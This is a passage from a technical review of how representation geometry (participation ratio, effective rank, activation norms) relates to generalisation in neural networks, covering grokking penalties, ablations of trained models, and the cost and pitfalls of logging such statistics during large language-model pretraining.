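| Transformer, combining permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 | 1.5 times |

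These are large effects, especially in the MLPs, and they show that a penalty on representations can change when a network generalises. But the speed-up is partly due to a slow baseline. When Kazanskii raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 and left out the penalty, the MLP learned addition in 27,200 steps on average. The MLP with the penalty learned about four times as fast as that. The results also depend on tuning. With the penalty strength that worked best for addition, MLPs learning to combine permutations still needed about 176,500 steps.

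Kazanskii found that dimensionality always collapsed before a network generalised. In ordinary MLPs, the participation ratio of the deepest layer fell to half its initial value at about step 19,100, but generalisation came about 264,000 steps later, so collapse alone wasn't enough. With the penalty, collapse came at about step 3,800 and generalisation followed within about 3,000 steps, so the penalty must do something that ordinary collapse doesn't. The target mattered little. For addition, a target of 64 of the 128 dimensions worked as well as a target of 16.

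The penalty may work through the size of the weights. It measures absolute variance, so a network can lower it by shrinking its vectors as well as by changing how they are distributed. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) shows that the weight norm alone can affect when a network generalises. Its matched runs started from the same weights and differed only in the norm at which the researchers held those weights after memorisation. Holding the norm 30% above its usual value at grokking delayed generalisation to a median of about 28,000 steps.

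Kazanskii doesn't report a control for the weight norm. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) describes a suitable control for a different penalty on representations. The researchers recorded the weight norm throughout a run with the penalty. They then started a run without the penalty from the same initial weights, used the same data, and forced its weight norm to follow the recorded values. If this second run generalised just as early, the norm would explain the effect.

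The penalty can also hinder generalisation. With a target of four dimensions, it roughly halved the time to generalisation in a transformer 32 dimensions wide. But only two of five runs generalised within 200,000 steps at a width of 64, and only one did at 128, although every run without the penalty succeeded. Kazanskii suggests that the target may need adjusting for wider models. Lower dimensionality therefore does not always speed up learning, even on the same task.

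*ORION* (2026) is another exception. It supervised a transformer's intermediate states to help it generalise systematically, and predicted that this would compress its representations. The participation ratio rose from 10.4 to 14.3 and the number of components needed for 90% of the variance rose from 19 to 26, but the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension fell from 12.2 to 10.1. The comparison used a single random seed, but it shows again that a claim about compression has to specify the measure.

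*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) also reports a pattern of necessary but insufficient change, but in the shape of the loss around the weights rather than the shape of the representations. It found that suppressing the geometric change delayed or prevented grokking in three families of tasks. Boosting the change had no effect on modular arithmetic, sped up learning on a bracket-matching task, and helped on a command-translation task only when the boost was mild.

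### Changing the geometry of a trained model

Another way to intervene is to alter the vectors of a finished model. Li and colleagues did this in their test on science questions, where Pythia-1B kept its accuracy when they removed its ten directions of greatest variance, but not when they kept only those ten. They found the same in three larger Pythia models and two OLMo 2 models. Even when they kept the top 50 directions and removed the rest, accuracy was only 0.31 to 0.33, while removing those 50 changed it by at most 0.011.

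This is causal evidence that the models' answers depend on directions outside the top 50. It doesn't show that a weak direction matters more than a strong one, because keeping ten of Pythia-1B's 2,048 directions means deleting 2,038. A fairer comparison would delete the same number of strong and weak directions. The result also complicates the link between compression and better question answering. If compression concentrates variance in a few directions, and a model can answer just as well without them, its ability can't depend on that concentrated variance. But deleting directions from a finished model doesn't test whether concentrating variance there helped the model learn earlier in training.

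In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) added random noise to the second-to-last layer of three trained image classifiers. The table shows the effect of the strongest noise reported.

| Classifier | Participation ratio before | Increase with noise | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9.8 | 219 | 1.5 points |
| ResNet34 | 9.2 | 217 | 1.7 points |
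| DenseNet121 | 10.0 | 666 | 75.7 points |

Across 21 measurements, changes in participation ratio and changes in accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, and Yadav concludes that damaged geometry causes lower accuracy. The two ResNets are evidence against this, because they lost less than two percentage points of accuracy even though their participation ratio grew more than twentyfold.

Suppose a cloud of vectors has a variance of 4 in each of 10 directions and none in the other 502. Adding noise with a variance of 0.36 in every direction raises the participation ratio from 10 to 197, although it increases the variance in the original 10 by only 9%. In DenseNet121, the noise may have obscured the useful signal, lowering accuracy while raising the participation ratio. Because noise changes both the information in the vectors and their geometry, the experiment can't show that the change in geometry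 caused the loss of accuracy.

Yadav also tried the opposite change, keeping only the 14 to 16 strongest directions, which account for 95% of the variance. This lowered the classifiers' accuracy by an average of 0.03 percentage points. Because accuracy didn't improve, the result shows only that the deleted directions were unnecessary, although Yadav calls it an improvement in geometry. Li and colleagues' result probably differs because the tasks differ. The classifiers chose among ten kinds of image, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and nine directions are enough to represent every difference between ten scores.

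### Interventions during language-model pretraining

Experiments on finished models and on grokking don't show whether the phases of pretraining cause new abilities. A direct test would apply a penalty like Kazanskii's to a language model during the expansion phase, to keep effective rank from rising, and compare it with a run with the same data and weight norms. A second comparison run would need an equally strong penalty on random directions, because any added penalty may slow learning. If the restricted model formed induction heads and answered questions at the usual points in training, expansion wouldn't be necessary for those abilities. Chen and colleagues ran this type of experiment when they suppressed syntactic attention in BERT, but they targeted a circuit rather than the overall geometry of the representations.

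Coupled Adam is an intervention on one kind of anisotropy. It removes most of the offset in a language model's token vectors, with little effect on the loss. None of the experiments described here directly controls the effective rank or intrinsic dimension of hidden representations during language-model pretraining.

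## How could these statistics be used on a live training run?

A developer can record effective rank, intrinsic dimension and activation norms during pretraining without trying to control them, and this takes little compute. But it is hard to tell whether a change in these statistics means that the model has learned something, that training has gone wrong, or only that the training recipe has changed.

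### What a measurement costs

Measuring these statistics every 1,000 steps would add less than 0.1% to the compute used by a training run with 4 million tokens per step. Li and colleagues used 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens, or at most 7.7 million tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so running that sample through a 7-billion-parameter model takes at most about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training takes about three times as many operations per token because it also requires computing gradients, so a step on 4 million tokens takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁷. One measurement therefore takes about two-thirds as much compute as a training step.

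Larger batches make the share even smaller. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, with about 50 million tokens per step during warm-up. At that batch size, the same sample would take about 5% of a step.

The calculations that follow the forward pass require little computation if researchers keep one vector per text. The table gives approximate computational requirements for N = 15,000 vectors and a width of d = 4,096, as in OLMo 2 7B.

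| Calculation | Cost grows with | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, all layers | tokens × parameters | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Covariance matrix, one layer | N × d² | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Eigenvalues, one layer | d³ | 1 × 10¹¹ |
| Exact nearest neighbours, one layer | N² × d | 2 × 10¹² |

The last three add less than 0.1% to the forward pass over 32 layers. But if every token's vector is kept, giving 7.7 million vectors, an exact neighbour search in a single layer would take more than four times as many operations as the forward pass.

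Li and colleagues estimate that spectral measures need about 10,000 samples and that the computation grows with the square of the width, but a wider model also needs more samples. Shirodkar and Narayanan allow for a standard sampling error in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026). When the data vary equally in every direction, this error makes the smallest eigenvalue too low by a fraction of about 2√(d/N) − d/N, where d is the width and N is the number of samples. For the sizes in the table, a width of 4,096 and 15,000 texts, that is 77%. The effective rank of such data would be measured as about 3,570 instead of 4,096, and at a width of 8,192 with the same texts, as about 6,230 instead of 8,192. Holding this error steady requires N to grow in proportion to d, and the computation for all three later calculations then grows as d³.

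Other measures take far more compute than these statistics. Shirodkar and Narayanan estimate that the local learning coefficient takes 10,000 to a million forward and backward passes per checkpoint. Of the 231 GPU-hours Billa used, about 146 went to linear probes and only 6 to effective rank for 380 Pythia checkpoints, or about a minute per checkpoint.

Exchanging statistics between machines can take longer than computing them. Collecting simpler statistics, such as activation and gradient norms, initially took about 15 seconds per measured step on Beam's 6,144 GPUs because the machines exchanged each statistic separately. Reflection AI cut this to about one second by exchanging them together, and could then log every 10 steps instead of every 100. Spectral measures needn't interrupt training, because a separate machine can compute them from saved checkpoints. Beam's pretraining run saved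 a checkpoint every 250 steps.

### What to record

The texts used to compute the statistics should stay the same throughout the run and should not appear in the training data, so that memorising them can't affect the curve. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 16 million held-out tokens from six sources, including web pages, scientific papers, code and Wikipedia. It averages the results across sources, but a training log should record each source separately, because a turn that appears only in code means something different from one that appears in every source.

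Every measurement should cover several layers and use the same token positions and text length. The log should record whether the vectors come before or after the final normalisation, whether the calculation centres them, and which formula it uses.

Each statistic needs a raw version and one corrected for outliers. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) found an effective rank of 1.06 in the middle layer of an unmodified Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Scaling every token's vector to the same length raised it to 309. The raw value could hardly fall further, whatever happened to the ordinary tokens.

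Norms should be plotted separately from the other statistics, with one curve for typical size and another for the largest coordinate. *Motif 3* (2026) shows why, using a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLP layers contain many small networks (experts), only some of which process each token. An added penalty suppressed spikes in a few coordinates, but growth spread to more coordinates and the overall size of the outputs kept rising. The report treats a largest value above about ten times the root-mean-square value as an early warning. This threshold is sensible because even among 40 billion values drawn from a bell curve, the largest would normally be less than seven times the root-mean-square value.

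Putting error bars on these statistics requires measuring them on several samples of text. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) drew five subsamples of 1,000 texts and five of 2,000 for each of four models, and each model's largest activation kept the same order of magnitude across them. That consistency is enough to confirm that a massive activation exists, but not to show when a statistic reached a turning point if it changed by only a few per cent.

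For effective rank, the repeats should be separate text sets of equal size, because the sampling error depends on N. Resampling the same texts with replacement would also invalidate TwoNN, since duplicate points are at distance zero. Changes between checkpoints are easier to detect by comparing each set with itself. Suppose five sets give effective ranks of 190, 195, 200, 205 and 210, and each falls by 2 at the next checkpoint. The fall is small compared with the spread between sets, but it appears in all five.

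### Changes in the recipe

Several routine events can change the slope of a curve even when the model has gained no new ability. The most direct way to test whether an event caused the change is to go back to a checkpoint from before it and continue a copy of the run without the event.

| Event | Possible effect on the curves | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate falls | weights drift towards a smaller norm, random jitter shrinks | continue at the old rate |
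| Weight decay changes | norms and massive activations peak earlier or later | continue with the old coefficient |
| New data mixture | some domains spread out while others contract | continue on the old mixture, compare domains |
| Longer context | attention has more tokens to cover | continue at the old length, keep the test texts short |

If the curve turns only in the main run, the event caused the turn. The model may still have gained a new ability at the same time, since new data can both teach a skill and change the geometry, so both copies also need ability tests.

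The learning rate can strongly affect norms. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a run in which the rate fell by a factor of 100 over the last 5 trillion tokens. With constant weight decay, the equilibrium weight norm that Velikanov and colleagues describe would then fall tenfold, though the weights might not reach it before training ended. Reflection AI's recipe largely avoids this problem by shrinking the weights at each step by a fraction proportional to the square of the learning rate, which keeps the equilibrium norm constant.

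NVIDIA also switched to a higher-quality data mixture after about 15 trillion tokens, just as the learning rate began to fall. A turn in the statistics at that point could come from either change. Separating the two would require training one copy of the run with only the new data and another with only the falling learning rate.

Such copies are practical even at this scale. NVIDIA made three to check the effect of its four-bit number format, starting from 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and switching to 16-bit numbers for 74 billion tokens each, about 0.4% as many as the main run used. A longer continuation of the last copy showed that the format didn't cause a later divergence in the loss, because the divergence also appeared with 16-bit numbers.

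### False alarms

Wang tested whether geometric monitoring could warn of damage during fine-tuning. Wang trained some copies of the small Qwen3 model at 15 times the normal learning rate, some repeatedly on the same eight examples, and some on maths problems at eight times the normal learning rate.

Whether effective rank rose or fell depended on what had gone wrong in training. Repeating eight examples left the loss on held-out text 75% higher than in a healthy run, yet effective rank was nearly twice as high, at 329 against 175. The worst model therefore had the highest rank, and an alarm set for falling rank would have missed it. At the excessive learning rate, the centred version of RankMe fell in all three runs, while the uncentred version rose in two of them.

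Wang then set alarms for both rises and falls in five statistics, choosing the thresholds from two healthy runs and testing them on a third. The alarms detected every kind of damage within 60 steps, but a simple alarm on held-out loss went off at the same time or earlier in eight of nine cases. The geometric alarms also went off in all three healthy test runs, and the loss alarm in none. These results come from one small model and concern damage rather than new abilities, but they suggest a reasonable standard, that a geometric alarm is useful only if it goes off before the loss alarm or adds information about the cause. Wang's alarms did add such information, because the direction of the change helped identify the type of damage.

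Calibration is harder on a large pretraining run because there are usually no healthy repeat runs to set thresholds from. There are also more chances for a false alarm. Monitoring five statistics in two directions, over six domains and four layers, takes 240 alarms. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm during the run, the chance of at least one would be 91%. Choosing a few alarms in advance would help more than logging extra statistics.

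### Forecasting from small models

Training a small model first could in principle show when to expect a turn in a large one. Billa ordered seven sets of text by their effective rank in Pythia-160M and in Pythia-2.8B. The rank correlation between the two orderings was above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints. With seven sets, a correlation that high means the orderings differ by at most two swaps between neighbours.

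This is good evidence that the texts have similar relative effects in both models. Random passages from the Pile had the highest effective rank and simple arithmetic the lowest or second lowest, probably because varied passages spread out more than near-identical sums in any model. But the ordering changed little during training, so it is little help in judging how far training has progressed. Suppose effective rank peaks at step 20,000 in a small model and at step 60,000 in a large one, with the seven sets always in the same order. The correlation would be 1 at every checkpoint, but using the small model's peak to forecast the large model's would still give a date wrong by a factor of three.

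The one exception in Billa's comparison was step 32, the clearest turning point, when the collapse was most severe and the correlation between the orderings fell to 0.54. The depth of the collapse transferred better. On six of the seven sets, the larger model's lowest effective rank was within 4% to 22% of the smaller model's.

For some tasks, the training step at which a model learned the task transferred poorly across model sizes. In Billa's purpose-built models, from smallest to largest, three-digit addition appeared at steps 7,500, 10,500, 6,900, 11,500, 7,900 and 13,000. The three larger models had a lower peak learning rate, which may explain part of this variation, but the three smaller models show no clear trend either. Changing the random seed typically shifted when the hard tasks were learned by 300 to 3,600 steps. The two Pythia models differ in size by a factor of 17.5, and Billa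 did not test a factor of 100.

Large models can also behave in ways that small ones don't. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) plots the norm of the experts' outputs during training, with and without a penalty on large positive values. The penalty limited the norm's growth and prevented a later spike in the loss. The developers had not seen this instability in smaller models. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the residual-stream norm in early layers began to rise near 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked near 11 trillion, which also hadn't happened in smaller models. The rise and the spike both came before the data mixture changed and the learning rate began to fall, so those changes can't explain them.

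Loss transfers much better across model sizes. Reflection AI predicted Beam's final loss from a series of smaller models that kept the ratio of tokens to active parameters constant, though it found little useful signal below 0.5 billion active parameters. Pythia models all train on the same 300 billion tokens, so their ratio varies from about 1,900 tokens per parameter at 160 million parameters to 25 at 12 billion. A proper test of forecasting would be to train models of several sizes at a constant ratio, fit the timing of a turn against model size, and predict that timing for a larger model before training it.

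### The scale of the published evidence

The table compares two recent open-weight models with the largest model Li and colleagues studied in each family. Training operations are estimated at six per active parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Active per token | Tokens | Training operations | Statistics reported or logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 × 10²² | effective rank, decay exponent |
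| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | about 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | effective rank, decay exponent |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | activation statistics, weight norms |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | residual-stream norms |

Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 40 times as much computation as training OLMo 2 7B and 300 times as much as training Pythia-12B. The strongest closed models may have used even more, but their developers don't publish the figures needed to calculate it. The published logs from large runs cover norms and outliers, which developers monitor because they can destabilize training. None of the large-run reports described here includes a curve of effective rank or intrinsic dimension.

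Such a curve could help show what ends the early collapse. In Pythia, induction heads form too close to the end of warm-up to tell which of the two is responsible. Beam's warm-up lasted 3,547 steps. If the heads' timing depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, and the peak rates are similar, they would form at about step 1,600 in a run like Beam's. If it depends on the number of tokens, they would form within the first 100 steps. Either way, they would form long before warm-up ended, and checkpoints every 250 steps would show whether effective rank stopped falling when the heads formed or when warm-up ended.
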